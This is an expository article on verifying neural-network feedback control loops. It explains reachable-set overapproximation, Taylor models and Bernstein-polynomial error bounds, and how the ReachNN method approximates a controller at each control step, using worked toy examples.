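# Bernstein-polynomial approximation of neural network controllers with error bounds

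## Verifying a control loop that contains a neural network: the problem in 2018

Bernstein-polynomial approximation of neural network controllers is a method for proving safety properties of machines that a neural network steers. A Bernstein polynomial is built from a function's values on a regular grid. The method replaces the network with such a polynomial for a short time and a small region of states, and bounds how far the two can differ there. Software then uses the polynomial and the bound to compute which states the machine can reach. Huang, Fan and colleagues proposed the method in *ReachNN* (2019) for controllers that earlier tools could not handle.

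A good conventional controller may have to solve an optimisation problem at every instant, which can take too long on board, and a precomputed table of its solutions can take too much memory. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) gives both as reasons to train a small, fast neural network to imitate the controller. Other networks learn the task by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Neither kind of training guarantees how the finished system will behave, and neither does simulation. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that runs from sampled starting states cannot show that no run ends in a collision.

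### The loop

The physical system, which control engineers call the plant, obeys a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u). Here x is the list of state variables, such as position and speed, and u is the list of control inputs, such as a force or a steering angle. The controller is a function κ from states to control inputs, computed by a network whose weights no longer change. (The words can mislead: the "control input" is an input to the plant, and so it is the network's output.)

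The network and the plant interact at fixed intervals of length δ, called the control step. At times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, the network receives the current state x and computes u = κ(x). The plant then runs with that u held constant until the next step. The usual model assumes that the network computes its output instantly and that f is regular enough for each initial state to lead to exactly one trajectory. If there are no outside disturbances, the only uncertainty is then in the initial state.

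Most of what follows uses a toy example. The state is a single number x, the plant is dx/dt = u, and the control step is 0.5 seconds. The network has two ReLU neurons (a ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z) for an input z) and computes κ(x) = max(0, −x) − max(0, x), which equals −x. Each control step halves the state. From x = 1, the network outputs −1, and half a second later the state is 0.5. The next output is −0.5, and the state falls to 0.25.

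### Reachable sets and their overapproximations

The reachable set at a given time contains every state the loop can be in at that time, from any permitted initial state. If the toy loop may start anywhere in [0.8, 1.0], its reachable set is [0.4, 0.5] after one control step and [0.2, 0.25] after two. An overapproximation is a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger, as [0.3, 0.6] contains [0.4, 0.5]. If the overapproximations for all times up to some limit contain no unsafe states, the system is safe up to that limit. An overapproximation that does contain unsafe states doesn't prove the system unsafe, because no trajectory may reach those states. Proving a system unsafe requires a set that lies inside the reachable set. Goubault and Putot later computed both kinds of set in *RINO*.

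A method is sound if its guarantee holds in every case it claims to cover. The function |x − 0.5|, which two ReLU neurons can compute, is 0.5 at both ends of [0, 1] but 0 at x = 0.5, so its values at the ends are not enough to bound its output. Adding a Lipschitz constant makes a sound bound possible. This is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Here L = 1 works, and every point of [0, 1] is within 0.5 of an end, so the output must lie between 0 and 1. This range is sound, though it is twice as wide as the true range, [0, 0.5].

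A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, which together contain a function's value at each point of a region. On [−0.5, 0.5], tanh(x) differs from x by at most 0.04, so x + [−0.04, 0.04] is a Taylor model of it there. A higher-degree polynomial allows a narrower interval, as in x − x³/3 + [−0.004, 0.004]. The name comes from the Taylor expansion, which usually provides the polynomial for a smooth function, but Wang and colleagues note that any polynomial approximation can be used.

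Taylor models are useful because arithmetic on them preserves the guarantee. Adding two of them means adding their polynomials and their intervals. Squaring x + [−0.04, 0.04] means squaring the polynomial and widening the interval to cover the cross terms, here by 2 × 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.04² = 0.0416 in each direction. Tools cap the degree to limit computation. With a cap of one, the x² term would also be replaced by its whole range, [0, 0.25], which would be added to the interval.

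A flowpipe is an overapproximation of the states reached during a short stretch of time. For the toy loop, the box [0.6, 1.0] is a flowpipe for the first quarter of a second, and [0.4, 0.75] is one for the second quarter. The formula x₀(1 − t), where x₀ is the initial state, is also a flowpipe, and a better one because it gives the state separately for each starting point.

Nearly all the work in this field at the time relied on Flow\*, a tool from 2013 that builds flowpipes in the form of Taylor models. Suppose the equation is dx/dt = −x, with x₀ between 0 and 1, and the flowpipe must cover the first 0.1 seconds. In integral form, x(t) equals x₀ minus the integral of x from 0 to t. Starting from the constant guess x₀ and repeatedly substituting into the right-hand side gives x₀(1 − t), then x₀(1 − t + t²/2). The tool next tries an error interval, say ±0.0002, and substitutes the polynomial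 and the interval together. The result differs from the polynomial by at most t³/6 + 0.0002t, which is below 0.00019 for t up to 0.1. Because this difference fits within ±0.0002, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution stays within 0.0002 of the polynomial. The flowpipe's value at t = 0.1 is the initial set for the next 0.1 seconds. If no interval of reasonable size passes the test, the tool can shorten the time step or raise the polynomial's degree.

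Verification tools enclose the reachable set because no algorithm can compute it exactly in general. Whether a nonlinear plant ever reaches a given state is undecidable even without a network. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue in *POLAR* that the same holds for the full loop, because a loop with a neural network controller can express more than two-counter machines, which are programs whose only memory is a pair of counters. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it ever reaches a given configuration. The tools therefore compute overapproximations over a fixed number of control steps, so a proof for 60 steps does not cover the 61st.

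Verifying the network alone is easier. Ivanov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the weights and input bounds, one can decide whether the outputs of a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids, the smooth S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), stay within given limits. For deeper sigmoid networks, the same result would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory. Practical tools also existed for networks alone, but they worked with linear constraints, which cannot express a nonlinear plant. Few methods for nonlinear plants scale even now, according to *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026).

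### Why an interval for the control input is not enough

By 2018, the obvious approach was to alternate a tool that bounds a network's output with one that computes flowpipes. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) had introduced a tool of the first kind, Sherlock, which computes the output interval of a ReLU network to within a chosen tolerance. Sherlock climbs along the network's gradient to a local maximum, then uses a solver to check whether any input gives an output larger by at least the tolerance. If one does, the climb resumes from that input. Otherwise, the local maximum plus the tolerance is an upper bound. The solver works on a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 0 or 1 and record whether each ReLU neuron is off or on.

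The recipe is sound, but it fails on the toy loop even if the output interval is exact. The state starts in [0.8, 1.0], so the control input lies in [−1.0, −0.8], and the next state is x + 0.5u. The interval doesn't record which state produced which control input, so the flowpipe tool has to allow every combination. These include the smallest state with the strongest push, which gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the largest state with the weakest push, which gives 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Neither combination ever happens, because the state 0.8 always receives −0.8 and the state 1.0 always receives −1.0. The true pairs (x, u) form a line segment, and the recipe replaces it with the square around it. The computed set [0.3, 0.6] is three times as wide as the true one, and the next control step starts from this set. Each step multiplies the computed width by 1.5, while the real loop halves the true width.

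The alternative is to replace the network with a function plus an error interval. With a deliberately poor fit, κ(x) lies in −x + [−0.01, 0.01], and the state after one control step is x₀ + 0.5(−x₀ + error), or 0.5x₀ + [−0.005, 0.005]. The plant and controller terms contain the same symbol x₀, so they partly cancel. After two steps the state is 0.25x₀ + [−0.0075, 0.0075]. Each step halves the error interval and then adds 0.005 on each side, so it never passes ±0.01. The table gives the width of the computed set under each method.

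| Control steps | True reachable set | Exact interval for the control input | −x with error ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 1.01 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 11.5 | 0.020 |

The same thing happens on harder systems. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) tried the output-interval method on a standard test problem with four state variables, a cart with a rotating mass, under a ReLU controller with 300 neurons. The overapproximation grew beyond tolerance after two control steps, although the initial set was only 0.01 wide in each variable. With a polynomial and an error interval instead, the computation went past 20 control steps. The output-interval method also failed on all their other benchmarks.

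This argument applies only to intervals that bound the control input in isolation. Wang and colleagues credit range-based methods with reusing well-engineered tools, inheriting their correctness and often doing well on simple problems, whereas tracking dependencies through polynomials in many variables takes a lot of computation. Some interval methods also account for the interaction between plant and controller. *Efficient interaction-aware interval analysis of neural network feedback loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) does so with bounds on the plant's derivatives. Using slopes also works for the toy loop, where the next state changes at rate 1 through the plant and −0.5 through the controller, so an interval computed from the total slope of 0.5 is exact.

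### Verisig, Sherlock and the networks that neither covered

ReachNN's experiments compared it with two tools that kept track of how the control input depends on the state. Each tool did this by exploiting one kind of activation function, the nonlinear function that every neuron applies to its weighted sum.

Verisig, by Ivanov and colleagues, converts a sigmoid or tanh network into a hybrid system, which a flowpipe tool already accepts. A hybrid system has several modes, each with its own differential equation, and rules for jumping between them. The sigmoid σ satisfies dσ/dz = σ(1 − σ). So, for a neuron whose weighted sum is z, g(t) = σ(tz) starts at 0.5 when t = 0, follows dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g), and reaches σ(z) when t = 1. With z = 2, it climbs from 0.5 to 0.88. Here t is an artificial time used only in the calculation. Verisig does this for a whole layer at once, then jumps to the next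 layer, resets every g to 0.5 and loads the new weighted sums. A network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes and 2N variables. Flow\* then analyzes the network and the plant as a single problem.

The translation is exact, so all the overestimation comes from Flow\*. In one test, a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons controlled a car too weak to climb a hill directly, so the car had to back up the opposite slope first. The range of starting positions was divided into 13 pieces. For 12 of them, the car was proved to reach the goal with a score of at least 90, and each proof took roughly 8 to 24 minutes. The proof failed for the last piece, which contained a real counterexample, a starting position from which the car scored 88. Huang and colleagues object in *ReachNN* that the hybrid system can become prohibitively large.

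At each control step, the 2019 version of Sherlock, by Dutta and colleagues, samples a ReLU network over the current set of states and fits a polynomial by regression, of degree 2 in all the tests. Searching directly for the largest gap between the network and the polynomial is too hard for existing solvers. Sherlock therefore approximates the polynomial by linear pieces to within a known tolerance, uses a mixed integer linear program to find the largest gap between those pieces and the network, and adds the two errors. *ReachNN*, by Huang and colleagues, describes the approximation as a piecewise polynomial, which is a little imprecise because the pieces serve only to bound the error, and Flow\* receives one polynomial with one interval.

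For the cart with the rotating mass, on a box of states 0.1 wide in each variable, the fitted polynomial was almost linear and its error was 0.0178. The polynomial varies by about 0.43 across the box, so an output interval would have to be about that wide, some twelve times the width of the error interval. Dutta and colleagues note that large initial sets cause large errors or require high-degree polynomials, and that the overestimation can still explode where nearby trajectories move apart before they converge.

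One could also turn a ReLU network into a hybrid system, with one mode for each region on which the network is linear, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Verisig's own construction needs the derivative of the activation function, and ReLU has none at zero. Dutta and colleagues say their method extends to other activation functions if each is replaced by linear pieces, but they tested only ReLU networks. An experiment in *Verisig* gives reason for caution. When Ivanov and colleagues coded sigmoids as linear pieces for a mixed-integer solver, the running time rose exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's rose linearly.

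That left out networks that mix activation functions. They are a natural design, since a tanh in the last layer keeps the command within the range the motor or valve can deliver, whatever the hidden layers use. For *ReachNN*, Huang and colleagues built an example with such a controller, which has ReLU and tanh neurons, 20 per layer, and acts on the plant dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u·x₂² − x₁ with a control step of 0.2. Of the published approaches, only the interval recipe could be extended to this example, and its flowpipes exceeded the tolerance at 25 steps, before it could show that the system reaches its goal. Any network that combines ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons still has a finite Lipschitz constant, which is the only property of the controller that ReachNN relies on.

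## Bernstein polynomials before neural networks, 1912 to 1987

By 1938 mathematicians could construct a polynomial approximation of a function, with an error bound, from only the function's values at chosen points and its Lipschitz constant, though none of them were thinking about verification.

Weierstrass's theorem of 1885 guarantees that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval as closely as desired. *How close is the approximation by Bernstein polynomials?* (2020) starts from this theorem. In 1912 Sergei Bernstein showed how to construct such polynomials. Konstantopoulos, Yuan and Zazanis, in *Polynomial approximations to continuous functions and stochastic compositions* (2016), credit him with the first concrete method and note that his proof came from probability theory.

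### An average over a grid

Take a function f on [0, 1] and a degree d, and evaluate f at the d + 1 grid points 0, 1/d, 2/d, …, 1. The Bernstein polynomial of f is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ (1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d. Everything after f(k/d) is a binomial probability, the chance of exactly k heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. This gives a second way to read the formula. Toss the coin d times, let K be the number of heads, and look up f at the grid point K/d. Then B(x) is the expected value of f(K/d). Moving x changes the coin's bias and shifts the weight towards other grid points. Computing B(x) involves no randomness, but nearly every proof about Bernstein polynomials uses the coin.

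The function |x − 1/2| from the previous section is a good test because it has a kink. For degree 2, the grid points are 0, 1/2 and 1, where f equals 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the formula gives B(x) = 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5x² = x² − x + 0.5. At x = 1/2 the coin is fair. Two tosses give one head half the time and no heads or two heads otherwise, so the average value of f is 0.25. The true value is 0, so the polynomial is off by 0.25 at one of its own grid points. An interpolating polynomial would pass through that point, but a Bernstein polynomial generally matches the function only at 0 and 1, where the coin always lands the same way.

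For degree 4, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 heads are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, and the corresponding values of f are 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The weighted average is 0.1875. Degree 3 produces the same polynomial as degree 2.

The thesis chapter *Univariate Bernstein Polynomials* extends the results to another interval [a, b] with the substitution (x − a)/(b − a), which maps [a, b] to [0, 1].

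For a function of m inputs on the unit box, each input gets its own degree dⱼ and its own coin. The grid contains every combination of the separate grid points, and its weights are products of binomial probabilities. Huang and colleagues use this definition in *ReachNN*:

B(x) = Σ f(k₁/d₁, …, kₘ/dₘ) · Πⱼ C(dⱼ, kⱼ) · xⱼ^kⱼ (1 − xⱼ)^(dⱼ − kⱼ),

where the sum runs over every grid point and the product over the inputs. A single ReLU neuron with two inputs, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how it works. With degree 1 in each input, the grid consists of the four corners of the square. The neuron outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three, so the polynomial is simply x₁x₂. Its largest error is 0.25, at the centre. Degree 3 in each of two inputs already needs 16 evaluations, and degree 3 in each of four inputs needs 256.

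A similar reading applies when the inputs are probabilities that add up to one, with a many-sided die replacing the coins. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Quasi-Polynomial Optimization of Fixed-degree Polynomials*, use this version to find approximate minima of polynomials.

### How fast the error falls

Bernstein's own argument requires only that f be continuous. If K/d lands within a small distance ε of x, then f(K/d) differs from f(x) by at most the largest change that f makes over a distance ε. If K/d lands further away, the difference can be as large as twice the maximum of |f|, but the probability of this is at most 1/(4dε²) by Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to bound the chance of a large deviation. Choosing a small enough ε therefore makes the first contribution to the error small, and raising d then does the same for the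 second. The resulting bound is loose: for |x − 1/2| at degree 100, even the best choice of ε only guarantees an error below 0.26, while the true error is 0.04.

Marc Kac improved on this in 1938 for functions with a Lipschitz constant L. Cui and Pillichshammer (2023), in *Bernstein approximation and beyond*, retell the proof in a version due to Mathé, and it takes a few lines. Since B(x) is the average of f(K/d), its distance from f(x) is at most the average of |f(K/d) − f(x)|. By the Lipschitz condition, that is at most L times the average distance between K/d and x. An average distance never exceeds the square root of the average squared distance. The average squared distance between K/d and x is the variance of K/d, because K/d has mean x. The number of heads has variance d·x(1 − x), and dividing K by d divides the variance by d². Therefore

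|B(x) − f(x)| ≤ L · √(x(1 − x)/d) ≤ L/(2√d),

where the last step uses the fact that x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4.

Several inputs need one extra step. The squared straight-line distance between the random grid point and x is the sum of the squared distances along each input, so its average is the sum of the terms xⱼ(1 − xⱼ)/dⱼ. Each of these is at most 1/(4dⱼ), which gives the general bound:

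|B(x) − f(x)| ≤ (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ).

Huang and colleagues take the bound from Lorentz's book on Bernstein polynomials. It is now standard, and *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks* (2021) introduces a similar estimate as an elementary observation. The only information the bound requires about f is L.

For |x − 1/2|, where L = 1, the bound is 0.354 at degree 2 and 0.25 at degree 4, while the true errors are 0.25 and 0.1875. For the two-input neuron, L is √2 and the bound with degree 1 in each input is 1, four times the true error.

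Without a Lipschitz constant, one can still bound the error by a constant times the largest change in f over a distance of 1/√d. Sikkema found the smallest constant that works for every continuous function and every degree, which Finch (2004), in *Moduli of Continuity*, gives as 1.0898873…. For a Lipschitz function this gives a bound of 1.09L/√d, more than double Kac's, so it is better to use the Lipschitz condition directly.

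The error is much smaller for smooth functions. For f(x) = x², the expected value of (K/d)² is the squared mean of K/d plus its variance, x² + x(1 − x)/d, so the error is exactly x(1 − x)/d. The error also falls as 1/d whenever the derivative of f has a Lipschitz constant M. Sopasakis (2026), in *Sampled-data optimal control of linear fractional-order systems*, proves this by writing f(K/d) as the value of the tangent line at x plus a remainder. The tangent line's value averages to f(x) because K/d is x on average. The remainder is at most (M/2)(K/d − x)², whose average is (M/2)·x(1 − x)/d, so the error is at most M/(8d). For x², where M = 2, this bound equals the largest error.

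In the table, "kink" means |x − 1/2| and "square" means x². The bounds use only the Lipschitz constant, which is 1 for the kink and 2 for the square.

| Degree | Kink, largest error | Kink, bound | Square, largest error | Square, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.098 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
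| 100 | 0.040 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |

The bound is nearly tight for the kink. The true error approaches 0.40/√d as d grows, compared with a bound of 0.5/√d, so no bound that covers all Lipschitz functions can shrink faster than 1/√d. For the square, the bound is 40 times the true error at degree 100, and the ratio keeps growing with d. A smooth function and a kinked one can have the same Lipschitz constant L, so any bound that depends on the function only through L has to allow for the kink. Reducing the true error to 0.01 takes degree 25 for the square and about 1,600 for the kink.

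Konstantopoulos and colleagues point out that, by a theorem of Voronovskaya, Bernstein approximations converge no faster than 1/d, however smooth the function is, unless it is a straight line, which they reproduce exactly. This exception matters for ReLU networks, which are linear on any box that none of their kinks crosses. On such a box, a Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each input has no error.

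### Better polynomials exist

Bernstein's polynomials, whose error falls as 1/√d in the degree d, are far from the best approximations of Lipschitz functions. Dunham Jackson proved, also in 1912, that the error of the best polynomial falls as 1/d. *Approximating Lipschitz and continuous functions by polynomials* (2023) explains why no method can improve on Jackson's rate, using a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 that alternates between 1/(2n) and −1/(2n) at the points 0, 1/n, …, 1. A polynomial that differs from the zigzag by less than 1/(2n) everywhere has the same sign as the zigzag at each of these points. It therefore has a zero in each of the n gaps, so its degree is at least n. Every polynomial of lower degree must have an error of at least 1/(2n) somewhere.

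Slow convergence kept Bernstein polynomials out of practical computing for decades. P. J. Davis wrote in a 1963 textbook that it "seems to have precluded any numerical application", and suggested that the polynomials might be useful where the overall shape of the approximation matters more than its closeness. Cichella, Kaminer and colleagues quote the remark in *Costate Estimation and Covector Mapping for Bernstein Polynomial Direct Methods* (2026). Their group has used these polynomials to plan vehicle motion, largely because of the shape properties Davis had in mind.

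### What averaging preserves

Each value of B(x) is a weighted average of sampled values of f, with nonnegative weights that add up to one, so the polynomial never leaves the range of those samples. If a network's commands always stay between −1 and 1, so do the values of its Bernstein polynomial, although the error interval around them may extend beyond those limits. Cichella and colleagues use the same property for trajectories. A path written in Bernstein form stays inside the smallest convex region that contains its coefficients, so a planner can keep the whole path clear of obstacles by constraining a finite number of coefficients.

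Averages also keep order. If f is never larger than g, then the Bernstein polynomial of f is never larger than that of g.

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, as with |x − 1/2|. By Jensen's inequality, the average of such a function's values is at least its value at the average point. The average of f(K/d) is B(x), and the average of K/d is x, so B(x) ≥ f(x) everywhere. For |x − 1/2| at degree 2, the polynomial exceeds the function by exactly x² on the left half of the interval and by (1 − x)² on the right half. The inequality also holds with several inputs. For example, the two-input neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) never exceeds its polynomial x₁x₂. If f is known to be convex, a verifier can use an error interval from −ε to 0, half as wide as the usual one from −ε to ε. But few controllers are convex over a whole box. Konstantopoulos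 and colleagues prove that in one variable the polynomial of a convex function is also convex.

Brown, Elliott and Paget (1987), in *Lipschitz constants for the Bernstein polynomials of a Lipschitz continuous function*, proved that if a function of one variable has Lipschitz constant L, then so does its Bernstein polynomial of every degree.

A short proof generates the number of heads differently, by drawing d independent random numbers uniformly from [0, 1] and counting how many are at most x. This works because each draw is at most x with probability x. For a second point y > x, the count from the same draws is larger by the number that fall between x and y, which is d(y − x) on average. The two random grid points are the counts divided by d, so they are y − x apart on average. The values of f at these points differ by at most L times the distance between them, and averaging gives |B(y)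 − B(x)| ≤ L(y − x). Konstantopoulos and colleagues use the same method to prove other results about Bernstein polynomials.

Their formula for the derivative leads to the same conclusion. The slope of B at x is an average of the slopes of f between neighbouring grid points, with weights that come from d − 1 tosses instead of d. None of those slopes exceeds L in size, so the slope of B doesn't either. Cichella and colleagues note that the slope of B also converges to the slope of f if f has a continuous derivative. This is useful for control, since the toy loop's states move closer together only because the controller has a slope of −1.

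The 1987 theorem applies not only to Lipschitz functions but to any f with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ A|x − y|^μ, where μ is between 0 and 1. The Bernstein polynomial of f satisfies the same inequality with the same A and μ. The proof by counting draws extends to this case because the average of the distances' μ-th powers is at most the μ-th power of their average.

All the published descriptions of the theorem are consistent with a single variable. Its review in the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, uses one degree n. *Bivariate Cheney-Sharma operators on simplex* (2016) cites it when discussing Bernstein polynomials on [0, 1] and treats two variables as a separate problem. With several inputs, the Lipschitz constant can grow, and on a triangle the factor depends on the largest angle. *The best Lipschitz constants of Bernstein polynomials and Bezier nets* gives the exact factor. The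 soundness of ReachNN's sampled bound depends on whether the constant grows.

The averaging in Bernstein's formula smooths away detail. Kelisky and Rivlin proved in 1967 that when the formula is applied repeatedly to its own output at a fixed degree, the result converges to the straight line between the function's two end values.

### Comparison with Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion builds its polynomial from the value and derivatives of a function at one point. Huang and colleagues don't use it on neural networks because ReLU networks have points with no derivative and Taylor models come without a theoretical upper bound on the error.

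The function |x − 1/2| illustrates the objection about derivatives. It has no Taylor expansion at x = 1/2, where it has a kink. At x = 1/4 its expansion is the line 1/2 − x for every degree from 1 up, because all the higher derivatives are zero. At x = 1 this line gives −0.5, while the function equals 0.5. Raising the degree doesn't reduce this error of 1, because the derivatives at 1/4 are unaffected by the kink at 1/2. The Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 uses values from both sides of the kink, and its error on [0, 1] is at most 0.25.

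The other objection is too strong as a general claim, because Taylor's theorem does bound the error if a function has enough derivatives and one can bound them. The theorem fails only for functions like ReLU, which lack those derivatives.

Where derivatives exist, a Taylor expansion is often the better choice. For tanh(x) on [−0.5, 0.5], the cubic Taylor model from the previous section has an error of at most 0.004, while the degree-3 Bernstein polynomial has an error of up to 0.011. The smooth-function bound M/(8d), which uses the maximum size of tanh's second derivative, guarantees that the Bernstein error is below 0.031. A verifier that uses only tanh's Lipschitz constant of 1 can guarantee no better than 0.289.

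## ReachNN, June 2019: one polynomial for the whole controller at each control step

Huang and colleagues posted *ReachNN* in June 2019, and a journal published it that October. ReachNN has the same outer loop as Sherlock, but it uses Bernstein polynomial approximation instead of regression and bounds the error with a Lipschitz constant instead of an optimisation solver.

A controller with a single ReLU neuron illustrates the calculation. It controls a cooling system in which x₁ is the temperature, x₂ is the target temperature and u = max(0, x₁ − x₂) is the cooling power. Cooling lowers the temperature at rate u and the target stays fixed, so dx₁/dt = −u and dx₂/dt = 0. With a control step of 0.5, each step removes half of any excess over the target. Both temperatures can start anywhere between 0 and 0.2.

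### One control step, worked through

ReachNN repeats these operations at every control step:

1. Enclose the current set of states in an input box, which is a product of intervals, one for each input of the controller.
2. Rescale the input box to the unit cube.
3. Evaluate the network at every point of the Bernstein grid for the chosen degrees.
4. Form the Bernstein polynomial from these values and undo the rescaling.
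5. Compute a number ε that the gap between the network and the polynomial cannot exceed anywhere on the input box.
6. Pass the polynomial and the interval [−ε, ε] to Flow\*, which computes flowpipes for the plant until the next control step.
7. Evaluate the last flowpipe at the end of the control step to get the new set of states.

For the cooling system, the input box is [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.2]. Let s = x₁/0.2 and t = x₂/0.2. The neuron outputs 0.2 at the corner (0.2, 0) and 0 at the other three corners, so the polynomial of degree 1 in each input is 0.2s(1 − t), or x₁ − 5x₁x₂ in the original variables.

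The neuron is convex, so the polynomial lies on or above it everywhere. The gap is 0.2s(1 − t) where the neuron is off (s ≤ t) and 0.2t(1 − s) where it is on. Both are largest on the line s = t, where they equal 0.2s(1 − s), and the maximum is 0.05 at the centre of the box. ReachNN cannot find this value exactly. It gets ε from either a formula or sample points, and both methods use the Lipschitz constant, which is √2 for this neuron. The rest of the calculation uses ε = 0.05, the smallest valid value.

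The plant is simple enough that Flow\*'s calculation can be done by hand. The control input is x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + [−0.05, 0.05] and stays constant for half a second, so the temperature at the end is 0.5x₁ + 2.5x₁x₂ + [−0.025, 0.025]. The polynomial part ranges from 0 to 0.2, so the computed temperatures range from −0.025 to 0.225, while the actual temperatures stay between 0 and 0.2.

The next input box is therefore [−0.025, 0.225] × [0, 0.2]. ReachNN builds a new polynomial from its four corners, and because the box is wider, the largest error rises from 0.05 to 0.0625. On harder systems, the method can fail because each error enlarges the next box, and a larger box leads to a larger error. A controller that pulls trajectories together quickly enough can offset this growth.

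With a nonlinear plant, the polynomials in Flow\* can reach a high degree. For example, a Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 in each of two inputs contains the term x₁³x₂³, which has degree 30 if x₁ and x₂ are themselves polynomials of degree 5 in the initial state. Flow\* has to cut off the powers above a set degree and move them into the error interval. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues set this cap between 5 and 12, depending on the degree of the Bernstein polynomial.

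A controller with several outputs gets one polynomial per output. The grid evaluations take little computation, since a polynomial of degree 1 in each of four inputs needs only 16 runs of the network.

### When the result contains every true trajectory

Theorem 3.1 of *ReachNN* gives the guarantee under two conditions. First, the flowpipes must contain every solution of the plant's equation that starts in the current set and uses a permitted control input. Second, at every control step i, the Taylor model of the controller must satisfy

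κ(x) ∈ P(x) + [−ε, ε] for every state x in Xᵢ,

where κ is the network, P is the polynomial and Xᵢ is the computed set of states at the start of the step. The union of all the flowpipes then contains the reachable set up to the time limit.

The proof goes one control step at a time. Suppose a true trajectory is in Xᵢ when the network reads the state. By the second condition, the network's control input is one that Flow\* allows for that state. By the first condition, the trajectory then stays inside the flowpipes for the whole step and ends in Xᵢ₊₁. Every permitted trajectory starts in X₀, so the argument covers all of them for every step the tool has computed.

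The theorem doesn't require the polynomial to fit the network well. For the cooling system, the polynomial 0 with ε = 0.2 satisfies the second condition on the first input box, but Flow\* would have to allow every combination of state and control input, as in the interval recipe. A better polynomial only makes the flowpipes tighter. Soundness depends entirely on ε, which must bound the error at every state of Xᵢ, although the network has been run at only finitely many of them.

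Lemma 3.3 of the paper justifies replacing the network with the polynomial P for a single control step. Under the lemma, the reachable set of the perturbed system dx/dt = f(x, P + ε′), where ε′ may take any value in [−ε, ε], contains the reachable set of the real loop. The lemma omits the condition that the control input is held constant, and without it the containment can fail. For the toy loop dx/dt = u with κ(x) = −x, the polynomial −x is exact, so ε = 0 is valid. If P kept following the moving state, the perturbed system would be dx/dt = −x, and the state would go from 1 to 0.61 in half a second. The real loop holds u at −1, so its state goes from 1 to 0.5 in the same time.

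The lemma is correct when P is evaluated only once, at the start of the step. Huang and colleagues make this explicit in *POLAR* by adding the equation du/dt = 0 to the plant's equations within each control step. The input box has to cover only the states at the start of the step, because the network doesn't read the states the plant passes through before the next reading.

### What the input box keeps and what it loses

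The set Xᵢ is rarely a box, because the Taylor models that Flow\* computes can describe slanted and curved sets. The Bernstein formula needs a box, so Huang and colleagues enclose Xᵢ in one. A polynomial that is valid on the box is also valid on Xᵢ.

The cooling system illustrates the drawback if it starts too warm, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.3 and x₂ between 0 and 0.2. The temperature is then at or above the target in every initial state, so the neuron computes x₁ − x₂ on the whole box and the degree-1 polynomial is exact. Even if the error bound for this first step were zero, the box for the second step would be larger than the set of reachable states. Each temperature has moved halfway to its target by then, and the reachable states form a thin, slanted parallelogram with an area of 0.01. The smallest box around it, [0.1, 0.25] × [0, 0.2], has an area of 0.03.

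The temperature is still at or above the target in all the reachable states, so x₁ − x₂ still gives the controller's output exactly. But the box also contains states where the neuron is off, such as x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.2, so the kink now crosses the box and the Bernstein polynomial differs from the network by up to 0.052. Flow\* has to allow for that error at every reachable state, although a polynomial fitted to the parallelogram would have none.

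ReachNN uses the box only to build the polynomial and bound its error. It then substitutes the Taylor model of Xᵢ into the polynomial, which gives the control input as a function of the initial state and so preserves the link between states and control inputs. In this example, the polynomial reaches 0.25 at one corner of the box, but the system cannot be there. After the substitution, the polynomial part is at most 0.15, which is also the largest control input that the real system receives in that step.

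The substitution cannot preserve any dependence inside the error intervals. In the first version of the cooling example, the temperature after one step had an error interval of ±0.025. A state at the upper end of this interval receives more cooling than one at the lower end, which should partly cancel the difference. But the intervals of x₁ and u don't show which temperature error goes with which control error, so the temperature interval after the second step is at least ±0.0675, compared with ±0.055 if the calculation had kept the connection. Huang and colleagues accordingly claim only that their representation partially keeps the dependencies between variables.

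### The Lipschitz constant, layer by layer

Both of ReachNN's error bounds need a Lipschitz constant L that is valid on the input box. ReachNN computes L in a single pass through the network (the paper's Algorithm 2), starting with L = 1 and the input box. For each layer, it uses interval arithmetic to bound the weighted sum that each neuron receives, finds a Lipschitz constant for the layer on those ranges, and multiplies L by it. It then computes the ranges of the layer's outputs for use in the next layer.

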